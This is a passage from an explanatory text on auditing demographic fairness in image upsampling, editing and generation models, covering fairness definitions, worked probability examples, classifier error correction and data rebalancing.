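In a second experiment, two of the editors received paired portraits of a man and a woman, along with 50 occupations. The result moved towards the sex stereotypically associated with the job in 84% of cases for one editor and 86% for the other. Because the input included both a man and a woman, some of these results may reflect which person the editor showed rather than a change to either one.

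Small edits to one part of a face also change other parts. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026), Nair, Pandit and Kerner tested six editors, including Nano Banana, on about a thousand celebrity photographs. The editors followed sequences of four simple instructions about hair, glasses, hats or head direction, and produced around a million images. An AI model listed the person's hair, facial hair, accessories and pose before and after each edit, and agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time. The editors made an average of 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. Nano Banana made 14 on one of the two sets of photographs and 19 on the other. For example, when asked for a bob cut, the editors often made the hair straight or brown as well.

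Nearly all the editors made more unrequested changes to men, especially dark-skinned men, and to older people. The result for men may be partly due to the method, since beards and moustaches were two of the eight features on the list, so men's faces had more features that could change. The groups were also small, with only 16 dark-skinned men, 15 dark-skinned women and eight older people in the set of photographs with skin-tone labels.

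Nair and colleagues also used face recognition software to measure how much each person still looked like themselves after editing. For most editors, the likeness score averaged 22% to 33% below the original's over the four edits. Differences between groups were less consistent on this measure. Flux-Dev did worse with darker skin throughout, and Qwen-Edit often did worse with women, but the other editors showed no steady pattern by sex or skin tone. Likeness usually fell most when the instruction was to turn the head. Turning the head exposes a cheek or an ear that the photograph didn't show, so the editor has to make up that part of the face even though the user supplied a complete picture.

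## Choosing what counts as a fair completion

An audit that counts who appears in a system's completions needs a target to compare the counts with. Equal shares for every group, shares that match the population and equal error rates all sound fair, but a system usually can't achieve all three at once. The auditor therefore has to choose a target before judging whether the system is fair.

If the input comes from a real original, such as a shrunken photograph, we can define a fair completion by reference to that original. Later work on this case starts from definitions that Jalal and colleagues proposed. A prompt such as "a person" has no original, so someone has to decide directly what share of the completions should show each group.

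### Four definitions

In the formulas below, x is the original, y is the input made from it and x̂ is the completion. The auditor divides all possible images into groups, such as pictures of cats and pictures of dogs.

Representation demographic parity (RDP) holds if every group has the same chance of coming back as itself:

Pr(x̂ in group i | x in group i) is the same for every group i

If 70% of men come back as men, then 70% of women must come back as women.

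Proportional representation (PR) compares only the totals:

Pr(x̂ in group i) = Pr(x in group i)

If 20% of the originals show cats, 20% of the completions must show cats, though not necessarily the right ones.

Symmetric pairwise error (SPE) holds if mistakes between any two groups balance:

Pr(x̂ in group i and x in group j) = Pr(x̂ in group j and x in group i)

The system must turn as many cats into dogs as it turns dogs into cats.

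Conditional proportional representation (CPR) applies proportional representation to each input separately:

Pr(x̂ in group i | y) = Pr(x in group i | y) for every group i and every input y

If 30% of the originals that shrink to a particular blurred picture are cats, the system must return a cat 30% of the time when given that picture. It therefore has to choose at random whenever the input could have come from more than one group.

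Any system that satisfies CPR also satisfies SPE, and any system that satisfies SPE also satisfies PR, because balanced mistakes leave the totals unchanged. The reverse doesn't hold. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* describes an imaginary upsampler that receives equal numbers of white, Black and Asian faces. It gets every white face right but turns every Black face Asian and every Asian face Black. Each group still makes up a third of the results and the mistakes balance, so PR and SPE both hold. RDP fails. CPR fails too, because the upsampler could only make these swaps consistently if the inputs revealed the person's race.

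In a second example from the same paper, the upsampler gets half of each group right, and all its mistakes on Black and Asian faces come out white. RDP holds, but half of the completions are white when only a third of the originals were. The paper recommends RDP for decompressing stored pictures, since users want the content of every picture back. It recommends PR for using small images as rough guidance for a new collection of synthetic faces, where the overall mix matters more than any single face. It advises against ignoring either one completely.

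### The definitions applied to one example

Suppose the mix is again 80% dogs and 20% cats, and each blurred input points to the right species two times in three. When the input points to a cat, the probability of a dog is 2/3, as before. When it points to a dog, the odds of a dog rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9.

The most probable completion is therefore always a dog. A system that returns it gets every dog right and every cat wrong.

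Posterior sampling returns a dog with probability 8/9 or 2/3, depending on the input. Its chances of getting a dog and a cat right are

dogs: (2/3 × 8/9) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 22/27, or 81%

cats: (2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 1/9) = 7/27, or 26%

Out of 1,000 originals, it turns about 148 dogs into cats and 148 cats into dogs, so dogs still make up 80% of the completions. CPR, SPE and PR all hold, but RDP fails badly.

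A designer who wants RDP can make the system sample as if cats and dogs were equally common. The species that the input points to then always has probability 2/3, and the chance of a correct completion is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, or 56%, for both species. RDP now holds, but PR fails because only 53% of the completions are dogs. The system could also return whichever species the input points to, without sampling.

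| Rule | Dogs right | Cats right | Dogs among the completions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable completion | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Posterior sampling | 81% | 26% | 80% | 70% |
| Sampling with equal group weights | 56% | 56% | 53% | 56% |
| Species the input points to | 67% | 67% | 60% | 67% |

The last row shows that RDP reduces accuracy less than the 56% suggests. Treating cats and dogs equally lowers accuracy from 80% by 13 percentage points, and choosing at random lowers it by another 11.

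Jalal and colleagues point out that one benefit of random choice is that a dissatisfied user can run the system again. With posterior sampling, a cat owner would need three attempts on average to get a cat if the input suggests a cat, and nine if it suggests a dog. But rerunning only helps people who already know what the original looked like.

The imbalance in the second row also appears in the experiment by Jalal and colleagues described earlier. When the generator was trained on 20% cats, posterior sampling made about as many errors on the 125 cats as on the 500 dogs, so the error rates were 56% for cats and 12% for dogs. They acknowledge that with two groups, equal numbers of errors always mean a higher error rate for the smaller group.

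The same pattern appeared in 500 human faces, which a classifier sorted by age and glasses after the upsampling. The system had no information about these groups. It removed glasses from ten adults and added them to eight others. But only five of the ten children with glasses were classified in their original group after upsampling, compared with 94% of adults without glasses.

### Why the definitions conflict

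Jalal and colleagues proved that no algorithm can satisfy both RDP and PR if one group makes up more than half of the originals and the inputs don't always distinguish it from the others. Under RDP, every group loses the same fraction of its members to mistakes, which is 4/9 in the example with equal group weights. Dogs lose 4/9 of their 80% share, about 36 percentage points, and gain 4/9 of the cats' 20%, about 9 points. A majority always loses more than it can gain, so its share has to fall, which violates PR.

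The conflict can disappear when neither group is a majority. When the training data and the 1,000 test pictures each contained equal numbers of cats and dogs, posterior sampling got 119 cats and 146 dogs wrong. Jalal and colleagues conclude that posterior sampling appears to satisfy both definitions in this case.

Whether a system satisfies RDP also depends on how the auditor draws the groups. Suppose a system gets 70% of faces right in each of three groups, white, South Asian and East Asian, and turns 10% of the faces in each Asian group into faces of the other. RDP holds for these three groups. But if the auditor treats Asian people as one group, a South Asian face that comes out East Asian counts as correct, and so does the reverse. The rate for Asian people rises to 80%, the rate for white people stays at 70%, and RDP fails. Jalal and colleagues proved that a system can satisfy RDP for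 both groupings only if it never confuses South Asian and East Asian faces. To satisfy RDP for every possible grouping, a system would have to reconstruct every image perfectly.

Most of those possible groupings have no social meaning, as they admit, so a requirement that covers all of them may be too strong. But the example needs only two ordinary groupings, and both appear in real audits. So under RDP, a critic can reasonably call almost any imperfect system unfair.

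CPR avoids this problem. Posterior sampling satisfies CPR for every grouping at once without needing to know the groups, a property that Jalal and colleagues call obliviousness. They see this property as especially valuable for groups without the power to make designers pay attention to them. They also proved that posterior sampling is the only algorithm that has it, because if the chance of getting a completion from any set of images always equals the posterior probability of that set, the system must be sampling from the posterior.

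Posterior sampling is also the best method by a measure of accuracy called representation cross-entropy. For each original, this measure adds a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the system returns the right group. Always returning a dog has the highest accuracy in the table, but it gives cats a probability of zero, which makes the penalty infinite.

The theorems identify the best way to use a prior, but they assume that someone has already chosen one that matches the originals the system receives. If a sampler has learned that 80% of pets are dogs but half of its users' pets are cats, 78% of its completions will be dogs, and PR and CPR will both fail.

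For a fixed set of groups that don't overlap, a designer can always find weights that make posterior sampling satisfy RDP. For two groups the weights are equal, as in the example. But this method requires group labels, and it gives up the guarantee for other groupings.

### A system that returns the same dog every time

Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, object that these definitions depend only on which group a completion belongs to. They imagine a system whose inputs always show whether the animal is a cat or a dog. It returns realistic and suitably varied cats for the cat inputs, but the same picture of a dog for every dog input. This system satisfies RDP, PR and CPR for cats and dogs, even though it is useless for restoring images of dogs.

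The objection works for one fixed grouping. If the auditor also separates poodles from terriers, the identical dog will be wrong for at least one breed, and the system will fail CPR. True posterior sampling would never behave this way. But an auditor can check only a limited number of groupings, and a fault can lie in a feature that none of them covers.

Ohayon and colleagues also object that every mistake counts the same, so a blank rectangle is treated as no worse than a face that just misses the boundary of the right group.

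Their alternative compares whole collections of pictures. The Group Perceptual Index (GPI) of a group a is

GPI(a) = d(p(x | a), p(x̂ | a))

where p(x | a) is the distribution of the group's originals, p(x̂ | a) is the distribution of their completions, and d is a measure of the distance between two distributions. A system has perfect perceptual fairness if the index is the same for every group. In the identical-dog system, the index is low for cats and very high for dogs.

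One possible distance is total variation, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Ohayon and colleagues proved that if a group's index is 0.1 on this scale, at least 90% of its completions are possible images of that group. At least 90% of the group's originals are also images that the system could return, a condition the identical dog fails.

The new measure has its own impossibility results. If two groups overlap more after blurring than before, their indexes can't both be zero. A system could get an index of zero for one group by ignoring the input and returning a random member of that group, but this would harm the other group.

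A further theorem, which closely resembles the conflict between PR and RDP, covers systems whose completions, taken together, have exactly the same distribution as the originals. If one group is a majority and any group's index is above zero, such a system can't give every group the same index under total variation. The theorem applies to posterior sampling with the correct prior. In the cat and dog example, if completions within each species are realistic and varied, cats, which are a quarter as common as dogs, have an index of 20/27, four times the 5/27 for dogs.

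To compare their measure with RDP, Ohayon and colleagues used an image generator to edit celebrity portraits into four versions, one for each combination of age (young or old) and ethnicity (Asian or non-Asian). They kept 1,356 faces per group, shrank them by factors of 4 to 32 and restored them with up to eleven programs. A classifier then checked whether each completion still belonged to its original group.

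By this check, most programs treated older Asian and older non-Asian people about equally. At the strongest reduction, they got almost nobody in either group right. The GPI, however, was clearly worse for older Asian people. When the researchers checked age and ethnicity separately, they found that both groups lost their apparent age equally often, but older Asian people lost their apparent ethnicity more often. The combined check did not show this difference because it counted a face that came out too young as wrong, whatever its ethnicity.

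An auditor using RDP on ethnicity alone would have found the same bias, so the advantage of the GPI is that it can reveal a problem the auditor didn't think to look for. Ohayon and colleagues showed this by tampering with inputs so that the restored faces had more wrinkles. A check on ethnicity didn't detect the tampering with non-Asian faces, but the GPI did.

The index still depends on how the auditor measures distance. The main results use features from a network trained to recognise age and ethnicity. Two general-purpose networks showed the same bias less strongly, and a third reversed it, making older Asian people appear better treated than older non-Asian people. The test faces were also synthetic. Equal indexes don't guarantee good results, because a system can perform equally badly for every group.

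An auditor also needs to know what went wrong, which a single distance doesn't show. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of individual features in neural compression, where one network stores a picture in very little space and another rebuilds it. Separate classifiers checked features such as skin type, eye shape and hair type, and the researchers compared the error rates across four racial groups.

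As the storage space shrank, African faces became lighter, while other groups' skin changed less. Standard measures of pixel error had shown almost no difference between the groups. Human annotators confirmed that the programs had changed people's features, but part of the measured gap came from the classifiers, whose error rates on blurred pictures varied with skin colour.

### Which population should supply the prior

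These measures don't determine which population the prior should reflect. A designer could base the prior on the training pictures, the people who use the system, a rule of equal shares or the individual in the picture. The designer could also leave the gap unfilled.

The training population is a convenient standard because the system already contains it, so nobody has to label people by race or decide which groups matter. It is a good choice if the inputs resemble the training pictures, as when an archive trains a model on its own photographs and uses it to repair damaged ones. Some systems would even improve by matching their training data. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, cite a case in which about 10% of generated engineers were women, compared with 25% in the training data. But web photographs mainly reflect who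 gets photographed and who uploads the pictures, so they are a poor guide to what the next user will look like.

For photographs of unknown people, the strongest case is for a prior that matches the population the model serves. Only a prior that matches the actual originals gives correct posterior probabilities, and posterior sampling then satisfies CPR. Minorities within that population still suffer more errors, as the cats did. The right prior also changes from place to place, so a company that sells one model in Lagos and Oslo would need to adjust the prior for each city. Jalal and colleagues note that representing groups in proportion to their size treats individuals equally, which conflicts with the view that historically oppressed minorities deserve particular attention.

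A designer who takes that view may prefer equal shares. For two groups, equal weights with posterior sampling give RDP, so members of the minority are as likely as everyone else to be completed as their own group. But the total number of mistakes rises. Per 1,000 originals in the example, equal weights reduce the number of cats turned into dogs from 148 to 89 but raise the number of dogs turned into cats from 148 to 356. Equal shares also depend on how people are grouped. If the groups are white and Asian, half of the people should be Asian, but if the Asian group is split into South and East Asian, two thirds should be.

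The argument is different for prompts, because a request for "a doctor" has no true answer that a better prior could help find. Smith and colleagues identify two rival targets in research on image generators, equal shares for each group and shares that match real-world statistics. They call the second "proportional representation", although it involves no originals. They also cite user studies in which pictures changed people's beliefs about how common a group is. These findings support matching the statistics if the aim is to avoid misleading people, but they support equal shares if the aim is to change expectations about who can become a doctor, especially where the statistics reflect past exclusion.

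*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system in which the user chooses a target and a language model looks up the figures. The paper's example target for "doctor" is 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. For prompts that have no relevant statistics, such as "a happy person", the system uses equal shares of six skin types unless the user specifies something else.

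Nizam and Davis's system records the chosen target and the sources behind it, so that others can dispute the choice and check whether the pictures match. Nizam and Davis don't claim to know the correct target. Recording the choice is an improvement on a hidden default, though a user can still choose a biased target. The check is weaker for occupations because the statistics use racial categories while the researchers measure skin tone, so they can only show that skin tones moved in the expected direction.

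An auditor who has declared a target still has to decide how far a system's pictures may deviate from it before the system fails. Smith and colleagues found that most studies set no such limit. They mention one audit that did, in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of American workforce statistics. A wider limit would have let more occupations pass, so an auditor should choose the limit before seeing the results.

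If the system knows who is in the picture, that person's own photographs are much better evidence than any population. Suppose the photographs give odds of 99 to 1 that the person belongs to the minority. A blurred input that favours the majority by 2 to 1 would still leave odds of about 50 to 1 for the minority. Using the person's photographs is the best choice for a family restoring a damaged portrait of a relative, provided the relative would have agreed to it. Inpainting methods that use a reference for the person's face also preserve the likeness better. But these methods assume that the identity is already certain. If an investigator supplies a suspect's photographs, the completed face will tend to resemble the suspect, whoever was in the original. Personal photographs are also unsuitable for a generic request, such as a picture of a doctor, because the user usually doesn't want a picture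 of themselves.

Leaving the gap unfilled is best where a wrong detail would do more harm than a missing one. The user keeps the blurred face and can see how little it shows. Leaving gaps unfilled only when the system is uncertain can still disadvantage the minority. Suppose the system in the example returns a picture only if one species has a probability of at least 80%. It then returns a dog whenever the input points to a dog, and nothing when the input points to a cat. Two thirds of dogs get a correct picture, but no cats do. A third of cats become dogs, and the rest get no picture. An operator who leaves some gaps unfilled therefore needs to compare how often each group gets no completion, as well as how often it gets a wrong one.

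## Measuring the skew in a system's completions

Once an auditor has chosen a target, the next job is to measure how far a system's completions fall from it. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* offers a worked example, in which Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues tested five upsamplers on faces from seven racial groups. An audit along the same lines has seven steps:

1. Fix the task, including the system's settings and the wording of any prompt.
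2. Build two sets of inputs, one with evidence about the attribute under study and one without.
3. Draw many completions.
4. Label each completion, and its original if there is one.
5. Correct the counts for labelling mistakes.
6. Test whether chance could explain the remaining gap.
7. Report the results for each group, with the choices behind them.

### Fixing the task and building the inputs

Small changes to a prompt's wording can change the measured skew. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label about 2,000 Stable Diffusion faces by sex. When the prompt asked for the face of "a person", 55% of the faces were female, compared with 23% for "one person" and 19% for "an individual". An auditor who tried only the first wording would have thought the generator nearly balanced.

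Laszkiewicz and colleagues gave each upsampler faces of 16 × 16 pixels to enlarge to 128 × 128. To see how the methods respond to skewed data, they trained each one once on FairFace and once on a subset they called UnfairFace. FairFace has about 87,000 photographs spread almost evenly over seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic. UnfairFace has about 20,000 and copies the racial mix of a widely used celebrity collection. More than 80% of its faces are labeled White, and only 0.05%, about ten faces, are labeled Southeast Asian.

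UnfairFace is also less than a quarter of the size of FairFace, so some of the improvement on FairFace may come from the extra pictures. A balanced set of 20,000 faces would have separated the effect of balance from the effect of size.

For the informative inputs, the researchers shrank 1,400 test photographs, 200 from each group. The small images keep some evidence of skin colour and face shape, and the researchers can compare each completion with the original photograph.

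If an input carries no information about an attribute, the attribute in the completion has to come from the system's prior. For an image generator, the prompt "a person" is such an input. It is harder to make one from a photograph, because even a tiny, blurred photograph keeps the average colour of the face. For each of the seven groups, Laszkiewicz and colleagues averaged all the test faces into a single picture, which removes individual features, and shrank it to 4 × 4 pixels. They then drew 100 completions from each of these pictures.

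One test uses shrunken average faces, each made from one of seven racial groups, as inputs that are meant to be uninformative about race. But differences in average skin tone may survive the shrinking. An auditor can check by comparing the completions of each input. If the input made from Black faces produces more Black faces than the one made from white faces, the inputs still carry information about race. Averaging the faces of all seven groups together would avoid the problem.

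### What balanced training data changed

Laszkiewicz and colleagues score each system's distance from a fairness definition as

Δ = k · Σⱼ (pⱼ − 1/k)²

where k is the number of groups, here seven. For proportional representation (PR), pⱼ is group j's share of the completions. The originals are balanced, so every share should be one seventh. The uninformative test has the same target. For representation demographic parity (RDP), pⱼ is the rate at which group j comes back as itself, divided by the sum of all seven rates. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and 6 means that one group has everything.

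In each table cell, the first figure is for training on UnfairFace and the second is for training on FairFace. Like PULSE, pSp and fair-pSp use a StyleGAN generator, while DDRM uses a diffusion model.

| Method | Wrong race | RDP score | PR score | Uninformative inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% → 59% | 0.34 → 0.12 | 0.86 → 0.21 | 5.67 → 2.43 |
| pSp | 56% → 37% | 0.24 → 0.04 | 0.71 → 0.13 | not tested |
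| fair-pSp | 46% → 30% | 0.16 → 0.03 | 0.53 → 0.07 | not tested |
| Posterior sampling | 33% → 31% | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 2.85 → 0.24 |
| DDRM | 68% → 36% | 0.70 → 0.05 | 1.49 → 0.04 | 5.20 → 0.08 |

DDRM depended most on its training data. It had the worst RDP and PR scores of the five after training on UnfairFace, and was among the best after training on FairFace. Posterior sampling changed little, and the difference between its two error rates was not statistically significant, but its pictures tended to be blurry.

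The paper also gives a measure that is easier to picture, the largest gap between any group's share and one seventh. For DDRM trained on UnfairFace, this gap was 0.41 in the PR test. One group, almost certainly white people, made up about 55% of the completions but 14% of the originals.

With uninformative inputs, the gaps imply that white faces made up about 97% of completions from PULSE, 94% from DDRM and 71% from posterior sampling. A perfect sampler trained on UnfairFace would return white faces a little over 80% of the time, because that is its prior. PULSE and DDRM therefore exaggerated the skew in their training data, as PULSE had done with cats and dogs, but posterior sampling did not.

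PULSE remained heavily skewed after training on balanced data, but in a different direction. It produced no white faces from the uninformative inputs. Nearly all its completions were Southeast Asian or Latino Hispanic, and one of these groups made up about 63% of the total. DDRM and posterior sampling came close to equal shares, except that both still produced far too few Black faces.

The other two methods always return the same face for a given input, so drawing 100 completions would be pointless. Laszkiewicz and colleagues added random noise to the 4 × 4 images to vary the output. By this measure, balanced data improved fair-pSp from 1.21 to 0.73 but made pSp slightly worse, from 2.20 to 2.57. They advise against relying on this version of the test yet, because they know of no principled way to choose the noise.

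Race labels also miss some kinds of loss. In the published examples, systems trained on UnfairFace failed to reconstruct bindis and headscarves. Training on FairFace brought the results closer to the originals, but headscarves still came out blurry. A completion that removes a woman's headscarf can still get the right race label, and the table then counts it as a success. The paper shows these cases as pictures and gives no rates, so anyone auditing how systems reconstruct religious dress would need to label the dress separately.

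### Whether the RDP score uses errors or successes

RDP compares success rates, but Laszkiewicz and colleagues' formula for estimating it adds up errors, and their appendix describes the plotted values as rescaled errors. The conference version has the same formula.

The published table must use success rates, as the definition requires, because some of its gaps are too large to come from error rates. DDRM trained on UnfairFace got the race wrong 68% of the time, so its seven group error rates add up to 7 × 0.68 = 4.76. A group with no errors would have a share of zero, which is 0.14 below one seventh, and a group with nothing but errors would have a share of 1/4.76, or 0.21, which is 0.07 above. The paper reports a largest gap of 0.27, which is impossible with error rates. The success rates add up to 2.24, so a gap of 0.27 means that DDRM got about 93% of one group right and an average of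 22% of the other six. The gaps for PULSE and pSp on UnfairFace are also too large for error rates.

An auditor who followed the printed formula would reach very different conclusions. Because the test groups are of equal size, one can convert the published scores:

Δ(errors) = Δ(successes) · ((1 − L) / L)²

where L is the overall error rate. DDRM's score of 0.70 on UnfairFace becomes about 0.16. Its score of 0.05 on FairFace also becomes about 0.16, so the improvement disappears. PULSE would have the best score of the five on UnfairFace, about 0.10, largely because it fails so often for nearly everyone.

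Both versions give zero when all groups fare equally, but they can make the same gap look small or large. If a system gets 99% of one group right and 98% of another, the success rates are almost the same, but the second group's error rate is twice as high. It is safer to report the raw rate for each group and treat any single score as a supplement. Laszkiewicz and colleagues also recommend looking at the results group by group, because a score can reveal a problem without showing which group is affected.

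### Labelling the completions

People can label a few thousand completions by hand, but most audits use a classifier. Laszkiewicz and colleagues used one made by the creators of FairFace. It identifies the race label of FairFace photographs correctly about 71% of the time. To limit the effect of its errors, they tested only with originals that it had labelled correctly.

That precaution doesn't apply to the labels of the completions, which are new pictures. If a system returned a new face of the right race every time, a classifier with 71% accuracy would still mark about 29% of them as wrong, which is close to the lowest error rates in the table, 30% and 31%. The classifier may do better on completions, because they resemble their originals more closely than a new face would. But without hand-labelled completions, nobody can say how much of the remaining error comes from the upsamplers.

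If the auditor knows how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to correct the total. Suppose it detects 90% of the members of a group and wrongly assigns 20% of everyone else to that group. If the group's true share of the completions is p, the classifier will report

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

A reported share of 34% therefore means a true share of (0.34 − 0.2)/0.7, or 20%. Nearly half of the faces that the classifier assigned to the group don't belong to it. Drawing more completions wouldn't help, because the reported share would stay at about 34%.

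CLEAM, a method that Teo and colleagues tested on faces from StyleGAN2, corrects a classifier's count using its known error rates. They hired people to label about 9,000 generated faces, of which 64.2% were female. A classifier that recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men gave a figure of 61.0%, which the correction raised to 63.8%, reducing the relative error from 4.98% to 0.62%. A weaker classifier, which recognised 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, gave 53.2% before correction and 63.6% after, so the correction removed most of the error even when mistakes were frequent.

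Uncorrected classifier errors can be larger than the effect being measured. Teo and colleagues point to three methods for making generators fairer, one of them their own, whose reported improvements were 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%. All three improvements were smaller than the 4.98% error of the better classifier.

CLEAM handles only two groups. With seven, an auditor needs a table of how often the classifier confuses each group with each of the others, and has to solve seven equations together. Some confusions are more common than others. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) found that the FairFace classifier often labels Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian, so an uncorrected audit could report many Indian faces in a system that produces few. The correction also becomes unstable if the classifier can barely tell two groups apart. If it detected 60% of a group and wrongly included 40% of the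 others, the auditor would have to divide by 0.2 instead of 0.7, which multiplies any random error by five.

The error rates must also come from pictures like the ones in the audit. *CLEAM* measured them on real photographs and found that they carried over well to generated ones. But *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran three gender classifiers on generated faces and found that they misclassified women more often than men, and that the gap widened when the faces had been generated with negative attributes. A single error rate for women would therefore undercorrect the results for some prompts and overcorrect them for others.

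Some recent audits therefore test their classifiers on generated faces. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used prompts such as "a group of three Black women", so the correct label for every face was known in advance. On 1,832 faces made this way, three classifiers agreed closely, scoring 0.94 for gender, where 1 is perfect agreement. Wei and colleagues ran a similar check on the eight generators in their audit, with 100 pictures for each combination of sex, race and age. Their classifier was nearly perfect on gender and reliably separated Asian from white faces, so labelling mistakes are very unlikely to explain a result such as SANA's 95% women.

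These checks assume that the generator followed the prompt. They may also be too easy, since a generator told to draw a Black woman may draw a more typical face than it would for "a person". Agreement between classifiers is even weaker evidence, because classifiers trained on similar photographs can make the same mistakes. Hand-labelling a random sample from the audit itself avoids these problems, though it costs more.

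An AI model that answers questions about pictures can replace the classifier, but it needs the same checking. In the portrait-editing audit by Seo and colleagues, AI judges and people both rated how well each edit followed the instruction, on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI judges scored all three editors higher than people did, giving one an average of 3.90 where people gave it 2.97. An audit that relied on the AI judges would underestimate how often an editor silently fails to make a requested change.

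### How many completions an audit needs

In the worked example, a corrected share of 20% based on 100 completions has a standard error of

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 100) / 0.7 = 0.068

or about 7 percentage points. The data would fit a true share anywhere from about 7% to 33%. With perfect labels the standard error would be 4 points, so this classifier makes the auditor draw nearly three times as many completions for the same precision. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 1,150.

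The classifier's error rates are estimates too. If the auditor had measured the 20% rate of wrong inclusion on 200 hand-labelled faces, sampling error in that rate alone would add about 3 points of uncertainty to the corrected share. Drawing more completions doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so a large audit may gain more from labelling extra faces by hand.

A large number of completions can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A thousand completions of one blurred photograph show what the system does with that photograph, but may not show much about what it does with others. Seo and colleagues produced 720 edits for each racial group from only 12 portraits per group, so unusual lighting in one portrait would affect 60 edits. The researchers describe their results as diagnostic and don't offer them as estimates for the population. They also fixed the random seed, so the audit doesn't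 show how much an edit varies from run to run.

Sample size also affects whether a system passes a statistical test. Laszkiewicz and colleagues used Pearson's chi-squared test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. All five methods failed it for RDP and PR, even after training on FairFace, and the three that could take the uninformative test failed that too. For the PR and uninformative tests, the test statistic is Δ times the number of completions, and with seven groups a value above 12.6 fails at the usual 5% level. DDRM trained on FairFace had a Δ of 0.08 on 700 uninformative completions, which gives 56, so it clearly failed. The same Δ on 100 completions would give 8, and DDRM would pass.

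Passing a test with few samples is therefore weak evidence of fairness, and a system with only a small skew can fail a test with many. In the PR test, every group's share for DDRM trained on FairFace was within about 6 points of the 14% target. Whether that is acceptable depends on the limit the auditor set beforehand. A useful report gives each gap and its margin of error alongside the test result.

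### Who decides which group a face belongs to

All these calculations assume that a face has a correct label. Laszkiewicz and colleagues define race by physical appearance and ethnicity by shared culture, and stress that racial groups have no biological basis. They use the labels only as a rough way to detect bias. People within one category can look very different, and the categories differ between countries and change over time.

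Skin tone is hard to measure from a photograph, though it seems a more objective alternative. Laszkiewicz and colleagues tried an automatic skin-tone estimate on FairFace and found it too unreliable to use. People also disagree about skin tone. When Sony's AI research division built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), its own specialists labelled samples of the photographs and compared their labels with those from two data suppliers. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on apparent skin tone was 0.53 for one supplier and 0.48 for the other, the lowest of all the features they checked.

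*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, which avoids part of the labelling problem by asking the people in the pictures to report their own age, pronouns and ancestry. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom gave consent and can withdraw it. In the supplement, Xiang and colleagues explain that they chose ancestry over race because people around the world can understand regions such as Eastern Africa or Southern Asia in roughly the same way. Some countries, including France, also restrict the collection of racial data. But some people don't know their ancestry, and it may not match how others see them.

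That mismatch matters for an audit of completions because if an upsampler makes a woman with Asian ancestry look white, the harm depends partly on how she looked to others in the original. Self-reports also aren't available for the completions, since no real person has the generated face. The auditor still needs viewers or a classifier to label the completions, and should have the same viewers or classifier label the originals.

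Collecting photographs this way is expensive. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and about $450,000 for checking, legal work and a data platform, or roughly $74 per published image, excluding staff time. It removed 3,848 images on suspicion that the person submitting them was not the person shown. A specialist then searched online for 400 of the remaining people and found 14, whom Sony also removed. Xiang and colleagues suspect that good pay attracted some of the fraud, since suppliers offered more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people.

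Even a collection of this size has few images for many groups when an auditor combines attributes. FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and half of them have nine images or fewer. Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people. They also used a stricter significance threshold when they made more comparisons. Seven groups, for example, form 21 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average even if the system treated everyone alike.

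Sony tested face upsampling, among other tasks, with FHIBE. The researchers ran two upsamplers, GFP-GAN and GPEN, and scored how different each result looked from its original, so lower scores are better. On a standard set of celebrity portraits, GFP-GAN scored 0.13 for every group by sex, age and skin tone. On FHIBE it scored 0.22 for people with the darkest skin and 0.19 for those with the lightest, a small difference that was absent on the celebrity portraits. The score covers the whole picture and doesn't measure whether anyone's apparent race or age changed, so an auditor would have to label the completions to find out.

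## Changing which completions a model produces

A developer who finds a skew in a model's completions can change the training images, the training objective, how the system samples completions, or the prompt. These methods differ in cost and in how much of the prior the user can see or control.

### Rebalancing the training data

The most direct way to change a prior is to change the pictures the model learns from. A developer can add pictures of underrepresented groups, or reweight the collection by showing some pictures more often. In a collection with 80% dogs and 20% cats, showing each cat four times as often as each dog gives the two species equal weight. Jalal and colleagues suggest training a generator on the reweighted collection and sampling from its posterior.

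In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, balanced data cut DDRM's racial errors by almost half but left PULSE heavily skewed. On a standard measure of visual difference, completions came closer to the originals for three of the five methods, stayed about the same for PULSE and got slightly worse for posterior sampling.

Reweighting takes less work than collecting pictures, but it adds no variety. The skewed collection in that benchmark had only about ten Southeast Asian faces out of 20,000. To give them a seventh of the total weight, a developer would have to show the model each one about 286 times as often as it would appear without reweighting, and the model would probably memorise those faces.

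Both approaches need race labels. The standard collections for training face generators have none, and many labelled collections are too small. Laszkiewicz and colleagues used FairFace, which is large enough, but its photographs are only 224 pixels wide, so the upsamplers could only produce much smaller faces than PULSE originally had.

The developer decides what the balanced collection contains. Users of the finished model usually can't see the mix, and can change it only by switching to another model or retraining this one.

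### Sampling from the posterior

Balanced data is not enough if the completion method exaggerates whatever imbalance remains. Posterior sampling avoids this in theory, because it returns each group as often as the evidence and the prior warrant. To carry it out, a program adds the two directions described earlier, one from the prior and one towards agreement with the input:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

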